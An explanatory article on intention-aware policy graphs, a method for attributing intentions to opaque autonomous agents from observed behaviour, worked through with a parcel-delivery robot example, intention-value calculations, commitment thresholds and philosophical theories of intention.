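# Explaining autonomous agents' decisions in advance by attributing intentions to them

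## Explaining an agent's decisions before it acts

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Delivery robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs are all examples. People who work or travel alongside an agent often want to know why it does what it does, but they can seldom look inside it. In one line of research, an observer instead records what the agent does in many situations, estimates which goals it is likely to bring about, and explains, before the agent acts, what the agent intends to do, how it will do it and why.

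Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying a parcel along a main street to a house at the far end. Halfway there, it turns right into a side street that a woman is waiting to cross. If she learned a few seconds before the turn that the robot was about to turn right, and that it intended to recharge round the corner before going on to the house, she would stay on the kerb. An explanation after the turn might come too late to keep the robot from running over her foot. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* gives a similar case, in which a passenger wants to know why a self-driving vehicle takes an unfamiliar turn.

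The woman and the passenger are explainees, the people or machines that receive an explanation. An explanation is proactive if it comes before the action and retrospective if it comes after. A proactive explanation is also a prediction, so it can be proved wrong within seconds. If someone says the robot is going to recharge and it rolls straight past the side street, that explanation was wrong. A retrospective explanation is given when the turn is already known, and recharging, roadworks ahead and a steering fault would all fit what the woman saw. Even if the turn was predicted correctly, its purpose remains uncertain until the robot either stops at the charging point or drives past it.

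A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where a delivery robot is, how full its battery is, and whether it still has the parcel. An action is one of the things the robot can do next, such as turning right or driving on. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Policies are often probabilistic, so at a given corner with a low battery, the robot might turn nine times in ten and drive on otherwise. An agent is opaque if its owner keeps the policy private, or if the policy is too complex for a person to follow even if they could inspect it, as with a large neural network that has learned by trial and error.

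### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In everyday speech, a belief is something a person takes to be true, a desire is something she would like to happen, and an intention is something she has settled on doing. Desires can conflict, as when someone wants to finish a novel tonight and also wants to be asleep by ten. Once she intends to finish the novel, she has made a choice, and other people can plan around it.

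The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as elements of partial plans that organise a person's activity over time. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described a similar architecture for software, in which beliefs hold information about the environment, desires hold the system's objectives, and intentions hold its currently chosen course of action.

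The delivery robot shows why intentions matter for explanations in advance. Throughout every trip, it may have both a desire to deliver its parcel and a desire to keep its battery charged, so a list of its desires would not help the woman decide whether to cross. She needs to know which desire the robot is going to act on now.

When engineers write an agent's intentions into its program, an explanation can draw on them directly. A robot with a learned policy may have no component that anyone could label an intention. If it has none, saying that it intends to recharge means that its behaviour is leading towards recharging and will probably result in it. Theories of commitment bear on how probable the outcome must be before the word "intention" applies.

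### Two meanings of "post hoc"

Researchers describe many methods for explaining agents as "post hoc", Latin for "after this". The term usually refers to how the explanation was obtained, so a post hoc explanation can still come before the agent acts. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) separates intrinsic methods, which make a policy interpretable while engineers design or train it, from post hoc methods, which analyse an existing policy.

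A post hoc method needs a finished agent, but it can explain an action the agent has not yet taken. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) calls policy graphs post hoc because they rely on external observation. These graphs are networks of simplified states joined by the actions that an observer has recorded. In the paper's cooking-game example, however, the agent's answers describe what it will do next. It intends to deliver soup, and it will move right, then down, then hand the soup over.

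An explanation method may or may not be built into the agent, and in either case it can explain an action before or after the agent takes it. The delivery robot can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Before the turn (proactive explanation) | After the turn (retrospective explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| **Built into the agent (intrinsic method)** | The robot's program stores its intentions explicitly. It reads out the current one: "I will turn right to recharge." | The same program looks up the intention it had stored at the corner: "I turned right to recharge." |
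| **Applied to a finished agent (post hoc method)** | An observer with recordings of past trips reports: "With so little charge it nearly always ends up at the charging point, so expect it to turn right." | The observer consults the same recordings and reports: "Turning right made it more likely to reach the charging point." |

Policy graphs belong in the bottom row, in both columns. The intrinsic methods in the top row can report the intention that actually steered the robot, but only someone who can build or alter the robot can use them. A city council that wants to check a company's robots therefore has to use a method from the bottom row.

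### What caused it and what it was for

An observer explaining the turn has to choose what kind of explanation to give. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations of those agents in the terms they use to explain each other. The psychologist Bertram Malle has developed a theory of what those terms are.

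*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) starts from the difference between intentional and unintentional behaviour. Suppose Anne studied all night, and was nervous about her test result, because she wanted to do well. Her wish to do well explains both, but in different ways. It was her reason for choosing to study. It also caused her nervousness, which she did not choose, just as cold weather causes shivering.

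Malle's theory has three kinds of explanation for intentional behaviour. Reason explanations cite the beliefs and desires on which someone based a decision to act. For example, a woman intends to run because she wants to get into better shape and believes that running will achieve this. A reason explanation for the robot would be that it turned to recharge and that the charging point is in the side street. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, citing Malle's work, report that about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour are of this kind.

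Explanations by causal history cite whatever produced the agent's reasons. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason may be that he broke a window. Her tyrannical personality may also explain the punishment, but she certainly did not think "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son". The robot's causal history might be that its engineers trained it with a heavy penalty for running out of charge.

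Enabling factors explain how an action succeeded. For example, the robot reached the charging point because the kerb was low and no van was blocking the way. Before the robot turns, an observer can give this kind of explanation only conditionally, because nobody yet knows whether a van will be blocking the way.

So someone who asks "why did it turn?" may want to know what caused the turn or what the turn was for. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that earlier work on policy graphs gave only the first kind of answer, such as that a robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be that it turned because it was at the corner with 15 per cent of its charge left. That may be true, but it doesn't tell the woman where the robot will go next. If she hears that it turned to recharge, she can work out that it will stop at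 the charging point, stay there for a while and come back with the parcel.

Malle's theory does not fully carry over to robots. Malle and colleagues hold that a reason explanation assumes awareness. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room" makes no sense if Anne did not know that he had helped. An observer cannot establish from a recording of a robot's movements that the robot was aware of anything. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concede that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be entirely right in formal terms, but defend it as useful because people routinely explain behaviour this way. This defence is reasonable if the claim stays modest. In Malle's theory, a reason explanation also assumes rationality, meaning that the action makes sense given the goal and the circumstances, and an observer can look for this in the recordings.

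### Purposes in moving shapes

People attribute purposes on very little evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the women only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

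Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people. Half of them explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman, and 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it. This agreement doesn't show that the viewers were right, because the triangles had no emotions. Heider and Simmel wanted to learn which features of the film produced which interpretations, and they said they were not testing whether the interpretations were correct.

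Their third group, of 44 women, watched the film backwards. Nearly all of them still saw people, but their stories varied widely. In the original film, the large triangle circled the house behind the other two shapes, and almost everyone saw a chase. In reverse, the smaller shapes moved behind the triangle. Four viewers said that the smaller shapes were chasing it, and five said that it was leading them, as a landlord might show tenants round a house. Which they saw depended on the characters they had already given the shapes. Heider and Simmel concluded that people cannot infer a motive from a movement alone. A disc that enters a house may be hiding, pursuing someone or being pushed, and viewers decide which from what happens before and after.

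The woman on the kerb is in much the same position, because she sees one turn and guesses its purpose from what she already thinks about robots. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that attributions from a small number of observations are anecdotes until someone checks them systematically. Suppose the robot recharges after only 60 per cent of its turns into the side street. Someone who watches three separate turns still has about a 22 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of seeing it recharge all three times, and may well conclude that it always does.

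People may also misunderstand agents that learn. Gimenez-Abalos notes that many existing methods show which inputs mattered for a single action but leave people to work out the course of action for themselves. People are then likely to imagine what a person would do in the agent's place, although the agent may have learned in a very different way.

### Testing an intention instead of guessing it

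In *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos and his co-authors argue against giving up talk of robots' intentions. It is a position paper that had not been peer reviewed and reports no experiments of its own. They accept that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions in the human sense, because they have no consciousness. But they observe that people use these notions anyway to understand and predict machines, and conclude that someone should therefore make the attributions carefully.

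They argue that people can trust a system only if they can predict and understand what it does. A single action is rarely intelligible in isolation because it usually belongs to a longer sequence, connected by a goal the agent has committed to. Citing that goal also keeps explanations short. In one of their examples, an agent that has moved up explains that it wanted a sponge, and it mentions where it believes the sponges are only if the listener asks. Goals also matter ethically, for example when a self-driving car does not slow down enough in a busy area and may be putting speed ahead of safety. If the agent is opaque, an observer has to infer its goals from its behaviour.

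According to the paper, it was still uncertain whether anyone could reliably attribute intentions to an agent before it acted. Some existing methods required prior knowledge of the agent's possible plans or tasks, and others required an explicit model of how it made decisions. A few worked from observation alone, with some success. The paper suggested a possible approach, which was to estimate a model of the agent's decisions from observations and then derive its intentions from that model.

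Intention-aware policy graphs treat people's natural guesses about an agent's purposes as hypotheses to test. An observer who suspects that a delivery robot wants to recharge must first write down what would count as doing so, such as connecting to the charging point when the battery is low. Recordings of the robot then show how often it was in a position to do this and how often it did. If it repeatedly stands beside the charging point with a nearly empty battery and drives away each time, the hypothesis fails, even if it seemed natural to the observer.

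The test covers only purposes that someone has proposed. If the robot turns to avoid roadworks, and nobody has considered roadworks, the recordings will be evidence against recharging but won't identify the real purpose. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues handle this by having the observer find the stretches of behaviour where no intention applies, propose new desires for them, and run the test again.

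## Calculating intentions from observed states and actions

Policy graphs began as a tool for people who work beside robots. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) presented a system that summarised a robot's policy and answered questions about it. They applied it to controllers written as if-then rules and to ones trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn rewards.

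A co-worker could ask the robot three questions: when it performs a certain action, why it did one thing when she expected another, and what it will do in a given situation. The answers listed features of the robot's surroundings, and even the answer about what it will do covered only the next action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues observe that these answers cover immediate results but not the agent's goals.

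Other researchers made the graphs easier to build and to read. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups situations that an agent treats alike, so that a reader can follow its probable moves from group to group. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CAPS, a method by McCalmon and colleagues that forms the groups automatically and summarizes each one in a sentence. Graphs like these let a reader predict several steps ahead, but they do not show which of those steps, if any, the agent is working towards. Intention-aware policy graphs add that information. A person proposes possible goals, and the method calculates how likely the agent is to achieve each one.

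### Recording and simplifying behaviour

The observer first records the agent in a representative sample of situations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise keeping the full recordings, because the observer may later decide to simplify them differently, or someone may ask an unexpected question.

Raw recordings rarely repeat, because details such as a robot's position to the nearest millimetre and its exact battery charge differ on every trip. An observer who treated each combination as a separate state would see most states only once. A discretiser maps these raw states to a manageable number of simplified ones. It usually consists of predicates, statements that are either true or false of a situation, such as "the robot is holding a parcel". Two situations count as the same state if every predicate has the same answer in both.

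A good discretiser must produce few enough states that new observations usually match old ones, describe those states in terms the explainee understands, and be able to express the goals the observer wants to test. If no predicate describes the battery level, the observer cannot test whether the robot recharges when its battery is low. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also recommend a measure of distance between states, such as the number of predicates on which they differ, so that an observer can match an unfamiliar state to the closest familiar one.

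*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) used a discretiser for a cooking game in which two agents make and deliver onion soup. The discretiser records what each agent is holding, how far along each pot is, and roughly where the partner is. It also records the next move that would take the agent towards each useful item, such as the onions or the serving area, instead of the agent's own position. In a kitchen with one pot, these variables have almost four million possible combinations (4 × 4 × 6⁵ × 4 × 8), although most are physically impossible. The recordings covered 1,500 rounds of at most 400 steps each, or at most 600,000 steps in total.

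Adding detail to the state description makes the agent's next action easier to predict but the next state harder to predict. In one kitchen, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compared a discretiser that left out the agent's partner with one that included where the partner stood and what it was holding. With the partner included, uncertainty about the agent's next action fell from 1.46 to 1.31 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Uncertainty about the next state rose from 0.52 to 0.90 bits.

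Choosing the discretiser with the least uncertainty about actions can also be a serious mistake, as an imaginary agent at a traffic light shows. The agent earns a reward for going up at green and a penalty for going up at red. It always goes up at green and left at yellow, and at red it picks left, right or down at random. Green is rare. A discretiser that treats red and yellow as one state preserves the important distinction, whether the light is green. One that merges yellow with green loses this distinction, yet has lower average uncertainty because it separates the agent's harmless random choices at red from its predictable behaviour at yellow. An observer can't tell from uncertainty alone which choices are important, and so needs some idea of the agent's goals before judging a discretiser.

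Researchers tend to choose the discretiser and the goals together. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) turned numerical driving inputs into named manoeuvres, such as turning left, and described each situation with eleven features. The researchers tried several discretisers and stress that the features must match the goals they suspect lie behind the driving.

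### Counting what happened

Once the states are simple enough to repeat, the observer calculates three probabilities by counting. P(s) is the share of recorded moments that the agent spent in state s. P(a|s) is the share of its visits to s in which it chose action a, and P(s'|s,a) is the share of those choices that led to state s'. *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues) presents a Python library that builds policy graphs from observations of opaque agents.

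Suppose an observer records 1,000 runs of a robot that carries parcels to a reception counter. Every run starts at the same point and ends when the robot delivers its parcel or parks at a dock.

| State | Times recorded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,079 | The robot went to the corridor 647 times (0.6) and to the dock 432 times (0.4) |
| Corridor | 789 | It went to the counter 710 times (0.9) and back to the start 79 times (0.1) |
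| Counter | 710 | It delivered the parcel 568 times (0.8) and returned to the corridor 142 times (0.2) |
| Dock | 432 | The run ended |

The table has 3,010 recorded moments, so P(corridor) is 789 divided by 3,010, or about 0.26. The numbers in brackets combine the robot's choices with their results. The robot might always try to drive from the corridor to the counter, but roll back to the start one time in ten because of a heavy door. Then P(a|s) would be 1 and P(s'|s,a) would be 0.9. Or the door might never block the robot, but the robot might choose to turn round one time in ten. The overall probability of reaching the counter is 0.9 in both cases, so an observer needs the two separate probabilities to tell whether the robot changed course or the door stopped it.

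### Stating a desire

The observer next writes down what she suspects the robot tends to do. In this method, a desire consists of a set of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, that would fulfil the desire in any of them. For the desire to deliver, S_d contains the counter and a_d is handing over the parcel. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot's desire to recharge, where S_d contains every state in which the battery is low and the charging port is close, and a_d is docking.

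Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concentrate on goals that an action fulfils. An agent might instead aim to reach a certain state by any means, or to stay in one, as when it has to keep a pole balanced upright. They consider goals of reaching a state equally easy to include, but had not yet extended the method to goals of staying in one.

Two probabilities provide a first test of a proposed desire. The probability that the robot is somewhere it could deliver is P(counter), which is 710 out of 3,010, or about 24 per cent. The probability that it delivers when it is there is 80 per cent. In the cooking game, this test ruled out some of the proposed desires for agents that never performed the desired action. But it covers only the recorded moments when the robot is at the counter, and a receptionist would like to know while the robot is still in the corridor what it will do.

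### The intention value

The intention value, written I_d(s), extends the test to every other state. It is the probability, calculated from the policy graph, that the agent will fulfil desire d from state s. One way to find it is to list every path p from s to a state in S_d, leaving out any path on which the agent fulfils the desire along the way. The probability of a path, P(p), is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The observer multiplies it by the probability that the agent performs the desired action at the end, and adds up the results:

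I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

From the start, the robot's most direct path to a delivery goes through the corridor to the counter. This path contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.432. The robot might instead leave the counter without delivering, come back from the corridor and then deliver, which contributes another 0.078. Or it might turn back from the corridor to the start before trying again, which contributes 0.026. These paths add up to about 0.54, but there are infinitely many others because the robot could go back and forth any number of times.

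There is an equivalent way to write the definition that avoids the endless list. Outside S_d, the agent has to move somewhere else before it can fulfil the desire, so the intention value is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by how likely the agent is to reach each one:

I_d(s) = Σ P(s' | s) × I_d(s')

Inside S_d, the agent may fulfil the desire immediately. If it does something else, it may still fulfil the desire later:

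I_d(s) = P(a_d | s) + Σ P(a, s' | s) × I_d(s'), where the sum leaves out the action a_d

For the parcel robot, this gives one equation for each state:

- I(start) = 0.6 × I(corridor) + 0.4 × I(dock)
- I(corridor) = 0.9 × I(counter) + 0.1 × I(start)
- I(counter) = 0.8 + 0.2 × I(corridor)
- I(dock) = 0

Substituting the equations for the start and the counter into the corridor equation gives I(corridor) = 0.72 + 0.24 × I(corridor). The 0.72 is the chance of going straight to the counter and delivering, and the 0.24 is the chance of wandering off and coming back to the corridor. So I(corridor) is 0.72 divided by 0.76, or about 0.95. This gives values of about 0.99 for the counter and about 0.57 for the start. The start value agrees with the recordings, in which 568 of the 1,000 runs ended in a delivery.

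A receptionist who sees the robot in the corridor can therefore expect a parcel with 95 per cent probability, but she cannot tell from this figure how long delivery will take. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as desires that they expect the agent to fulfil "(soon)", although the sum includes paths of every length. The robot has only a 72 per cent probability of going straight to the counter and delivering, and the other 23 percentage points come from runs in which it turns back at least once. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also treats an agent's intentions as a matter of reaching goals with no time limit, but it assumes the agent always chooses the same action in the same state.

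Without a time limit, an agent that moves aimlessly can have a high intention value. If a robot wandered at random around a closed building with no dock, and sometimes handed over its parcel when it happened to be at the counter, it would deliver eventually. Its intention value for delivery would therefore be 1 everywhere in the building. That value would be a correct forecast but a poor reason to say that the robot was trying to deliver anything. An observer could rule out such cases by counting only deliveries within a set number of steps, such as the next ten.

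### Working backwards from the goal

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate intention values backwards from the goal. They first set every value to zero. For each state in S_d, they add the probability that the agent performs the desired action there to the state's value. For each state that can lead to it, they multiply the amount just added by the probability of that step and add the result to the earlier state's value. They then repeat this from each earlier state.

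For the parcel robot, the counter begins with 0.8. The robot gets from the corridor to the counter with probability 0.9, so the corridor receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It gets from the start to the corridor with probability 0.6, so the start receives 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.432. The counter can also lead back to the corridor, with probability 0.2, so the counter receives another 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, which in turn adds about 0.13 to the corridor. Each trip round the loop adds less than the one before, and the totals approach 0.57 for the start, 0.95 for the corridor and 0.99 for the counter.

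The calculation never passes backwards through an action that fulfils the desire. Suppose the robot returned to the start for another parcel after each delivery. If the calculation followed the delivery back to the counter, it would add the second delivery to the first, and the third to those. The result would be the average number of deliveries, about 1.3 from the start and 2.2 from the corridor, rather than a probability. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore exclude the fulfilling action when they work backwards from a later state to a state in S_d. They still include the agent's other possible actions there, such as leaving the counter with the parcel.

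Loops could keep the calculation going forever, so it also needs a cutoff. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues usually stop following a path when the amount to pass back falls to 0.0001 or less. This leaves each intention value either unchanged or slightly too low. In the parcel example, the corridor gets 0.9461 instead of 0.9474. The shortfall of about 0.0012 is twelve times the cutoff because the calculation has discarded many small amounts.

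The shortfall hardly matters for four states. In a large graph, though, an agent might have 2,000 routes to its goal, each with a probability of 0.00005. Together they would give it a 10 per cent chance of getting there, and the calculation would discard all of them. An observer can avoid the problem by solving the equations directly, as with the four above, if the graph is small enough. The observer must first assign zero to every state from which the agent can never reach the goal. Otherwise a robot stuck at a dock would have the equation I(dock) = I(dock), which is true of any number.

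### What the simplified states hide

The calculation assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to what the agent will do next. This allows the probabilities of successive steps to be multiplied, even when no single recording contains them all in that order. The simplified states may lack this property even if the raw situation has it, because the discretiser may have discarded something the agent responds to. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* calls the Markov property a simplifying assumption, since two situations in the same group can have different chances of leading to other groups.

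The parcel robot's table is compatible with a serious failure of this kind. On 647 of its 789 visits to the corridor, the robot had just come from the start, and on the other 142 it had just left the counter without delivering. Suppose that all 79 of its turns back to the start were among those 142 visits. The robot would then always continue to the counter when it came from the start, but it would turn back more often than not after a failed delivery. Every count in the table and the calculated intention value of 0.95 would stay the same, but the true probability of a delivery after a failed attempt would be only about 0.74.

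An observer with the original recordings can check for this by calculating the share of visits to the corridor that were followed by a delivery later in the same run, and comparing it with the intention value. Here the share would be about 91 per cent, compared with an intention value of 95 per cent. She could then add a predicate for whether the robot has already been to the counter, to separate the two kinds of visit into different states. The extra predicate makes the graph more accurate but leaves fewer observations of each state.

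In earlier work from Barcelona, *Applying and Verifying an Explainability*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao noted that it can be hard to tell whether an explanation matches what a trained agent does. One check is to build a substitute agent that chooses its actions according to the frequencies in the policy graph, and compare its performance with the original's. If the substitute does much worse, the graph has probably lost something that the original agent uses. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also treat better performance as a warning, because the graph may have captured a different policy. The comparison requires access to the environment, which an outside observer may not have.

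### Rare and unseen situations

The intention value is a single number with no margin of error, however few observations it is based on. The parcel robot delivered on 568 of 710 visits to the counter, so its long-run rate is probably between 77 and 83 per cent. Eight deliveries in ten visits would give the same value, 0.8, but the long-run rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. The situations that most need explaining are often rare, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge, so the least certain values may be the ones people care about most. An observer could reduce this problem by reporting how many visits each estimate is based on.

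Some situations may not appear in the recordings. The observer can use the closest known state instead, but the robot may behave quite differently in two states that differ by a single predicate, such as whether it is carrying a parcel. If the robot never took a certain action in a certain state, the graph contains no estimate of what would have followed. An observer who can only watch has to wait for the robot to take the missing actions, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that someone with access to the environment could explore them deliberately.

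Some environments may be too complicated to describe with any convenient set of predicates. For example, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave chess to future work because a simplified description of the board would lose information needed for an explanation.

### Desires that a person has to supply

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues considered finding desires automatically instead of asking the explainee to propose them, for instance by looking for states in which an agent nearly always does the same thing. They warn that accidental patterns can produce nonsensical explanations. They also warn that the explainee would still have to work out why the agent might want such a thing, whereas she already understands a desire she proposes herself.

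A high intention value means that an event is likely, but not that it is the agent's purpose. Suppose the corridor lights come on whenever the parcel robot enters. An observer could propose a desire to switch on the lights, where S_d contains the start and a_d is the move into the corridor. This desire's intention value at the start would be 0.6, higher than the 0.57 for delivery. Most people would still call the lights a side effect, but they would be relying on what they know about parcel robots, because the calculation does not distinguish a purpose from a side effect.

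The calculation also treats each desire separately. If a robot could deliver a parcel or collect the post, its two intention values would not directly indicate which task it puts first. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese criticises existing approaches for often assuming that an agent has a single goal or several independent ones. Her doctoral research aims to explain how agents pursue and prioritise multiple intentions.

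### Revising the graph

The first discretiser and desires may be poor guesses, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues include a procedure for improving them. The observer tracks the intention values over a recorded run and looks for stretches that the current graph explains badly. If she cannot record more runs, she can simulate some from the graph.

In some stretches, no intention value reaches the commitment threshold, the lowest value at which the explainee is willing to attribute an intention to the agent. The agent may have no goal it can pursue at that point, or it may have one that nobody has proposed. In other stretches, an intention appears but goes unfulfilled, either because its value drops below the threshold or because it stays high for a long time without the agent performing the action. The agent may have prioritised something else or behaved irrationally, or the discretiser may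 have merged two situations in which the agent behaves differently. The procedure finds these stretches, but a person has to decide which explanation fits.

An observer of the parcel robot would soon notice the 432 runs that ended at the dock. She might propose a desire to recharge, which the robot fulfils by driving from the start to the dock. The intention value for recharging at the start is about 0.43, against 0.57 for delivery, so neither is a safe prediction. She might then suspect that the robot's choice depends on its battery and check the full recordings. Suppose the battery was low on 40 per cent of the robot's visits to the start, whether or not it had just turned back from the corridor, and that it went to the dock on exactly those visits. If she adds a predicate for low battery, which splits the start into two states, the intention value for delivery becomes 0 when the battery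 is low and about 0.95 when it is not, making the forecast useful.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the procedure on a cooking-game agent that had learned to work with an imitation of a human player. The agent depended on its partner to pass onions and plates over a counter. For about 30 steps it had intentions to add an onion to each of two pots, and then it used only one. The researchers concluded that it was choosing between the pots at random and suggested that it should favour one that was not already cooking.

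Later, the agent spent about 80 steps with no attributed intention. Both pots held finished soup, and it could do nothing useful until its partner passed it a plate, which took a while. Towards the end of the run, the agent was holding soup close to the serving area but kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter. This situation had never occurred in the recordings used to build the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear so that its partner could pass plates, and had never seen an onion there while holding soup. They propose training it further on such cases.

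An observer who keeps revising her discretiser and desires against the same recordings may find a combination that fits them well by luck. In the driving study, for example, the researchers chose their discretiser partly because it scored well on the same measures they later reported. To guard against this, an observer can set some recordings aside before she starts, then check whether the agent in them fulfils its attributed intentions as often as the revised graph predicts.

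## The commitment threshold

When the parcel robot sets off, the probability that it will deliver is about 0.57, so a receptionist may hesitate to say that it intends to deliver. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave that decision to the explainee, who picks a commitment threshold, C, above 0 and no higher than 1. She attributes the intention to the robot in the states where the intention value is at least C.

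The threshold was added because people can badly overestimate small probabilities. Someone who hears that a robot has a 5 per cent intention of entering the kitchen may remember the kitchen but forget the percentage.

A sensible threshold depends on what the explainee plans to do with the answer. Suppose the receptionist needs one minute to clear the counter, and saves three minutes if a parcel then arrives. Clearing it saves time on average whenever the probability of delivery is above one in three. If she had to cancel a meeting to sign for the parcel, she would want to be much surer.

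### Measuring interpretability and reliability

A higher threshold gives the explainee fewer attributions, but the agent is more likely to fulfil each one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure both effects. They write S(I_d) for the set of states in which the intention value for desire d reaches C. The attributed intention probability is the share of recorded moments that the agent spends in those states:

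Attributed intention probability = Σ P(s), summed over the states in S(I_d)

The expected intention probability is the average intention value over the same moments:

Expected intention probability = Σ I_d(s) × P(s) ÷ Σ P(s), with both sums over the states in S(I_d)

The attributed intention probability measures interpretability, because an observer can say what an action is for only when she can attribute an intention to it. The expected intention probability measures reliability, because it estimates how often the agent fulfils the intentions she attributes. Both ideas come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a helpful speaker is clear and truthful. Clarity and truthfulness can conflict, since the most truthful explanation of an agent might be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the clearest might be a simplification that misleads.

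The parcel robot's recordings contain 3,010 moments, counting each entry into the dock as one moment. The robot's intention values are about 0.57 at the start, 0.95 in the corridor, 0.99 at the counter and 0 at the dock.

| Threshold C | States where the robot has the intention to deliver | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Start, corridor, counter | 86% | 80% |
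| 0.6 | Corridor, counter | 50% | 97% |
| 0.96 | Counter | 24% | 99% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the corridor and counter account for 1,499 of the 3,010 moments, or about half. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds the 1,079 moments at the start, whose value of 0.57 pulls the average down to 0.80. The results change only when the threshold passes one of the robot's intention values. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore give identical figures, but raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.58 reduces the share of moments with an attributed intention by 36 percentage points.

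Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest plotting the two measures against each other for many thresholds, so that an explainee can choose the balance she prefers. If no threshold gives reasonably high values for both, the proposed desires do not capture what the agent does.

The expected intention probability cannot fall below C, because it is an average of values that are all at least C. A threshold of 0.9 therefore guarantees a reliability of at least 0.9, even for a graph based on a handful of observations.

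It also averages over moments, which can make the method look more reliable than it is. With a threshold of 0.5, the receptionist attributes the intention at the beginning of all 1,000 runs. The robot delivers in 568 of them, so her first attribution comes true 57 per cent of the time. The average is higher, at 80 per cent, because successful runs also pass through the corridor and the counter, where the values are high. With a threshold of 0.6, she waits until the robot reaches the corridor, which happens in about 600 runs. It delivers in about 95 per cent of those, close to the calculated 97 per cent.

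The attributed intention probability depends on how the observer counts time. If she recorded ten moments for every stay at the dock instead of one, the probability at a threshold of 0.5 would drop from 86 to 37 per cent, even though the robot's behaviour would be the same.

To cover several desires together, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define an aggregate called "Any". Its value in each state is the highest intention value among all the desires:

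I_Any(s) = max I_d(s), taken over all desires d

At the start, the value is 0.57 for delivering and 0.43 for recharging, so the aggregate is 0.57. The robot will certainly do one or the other, but with a threshold of 0.6 the observer would attribute no intention to it.

Adding a desire can make more behaviour interpretable but lower the aggregate's reliability. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write that adding desires doesn't affect reliability, which is true of each desire separately but not always of the aggregate. Suppose the observer adds the desire to switch on the corridor lights, whose value at the start just meets the threshold of 0.6. The aggregate's attributed intention probability rises from 50 to 86 per cent, but its expected intention probability falls from 97 to 81 per cent. The robot looks much more interpretable because the observer can now explain its behaviour at the start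 by this desire.

The interpretability measure records how often the observer can attribute an intention to the agent. It does not test whether anyone finds the resulting explanations helpful, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues left studies with people to future work.

### Commitment in theories of agency

The word "commitment" usually describes the agent. In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) gives the examples of keeping a promise and being determined to stick to a goal. For Bratman, an intention is a partial plan that the agent is committed to carrying out. *the will*, an essay that draws on his work, adds that intentions tend to sustain themselves. Someone who has decided to take the train to her sister's does not reconsider flying each time she sees an airline advertisement.

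Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), made this idea precise by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Their theory treats an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until she believes she has achieved it or never will. In a weaker form of commitment, she may also drop the goal when her reason for it disappears, for example if she was going to buy a present and hears that the party has been cancelled.

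Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intentions the same standing as beliefs and goals instead of defining them in terms of the other two. This let them describe agents with different commitment strategies. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* distinguishes three, which the parcel robot can illustrate:

- With blind commitment, the robot keeps trying until it has delivered the parcel, even if the reception desk has moved to another building.
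- With single-minded commitment, it also stops if it comes to believe that delivery is impossible.
- With open-minded commitment, it also stops if it no longer wants to deliver, perhaps because the sender has cancelled the order.

Researchers still use "intention" to mean a kind of commitment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines it as a commitment with a persistence condition, which specifies how long the intention should stay in force. An intention can also be inactive without lapsing. A robot committed to recharging every night still has that intention while it delivers parcels in the afternoon.

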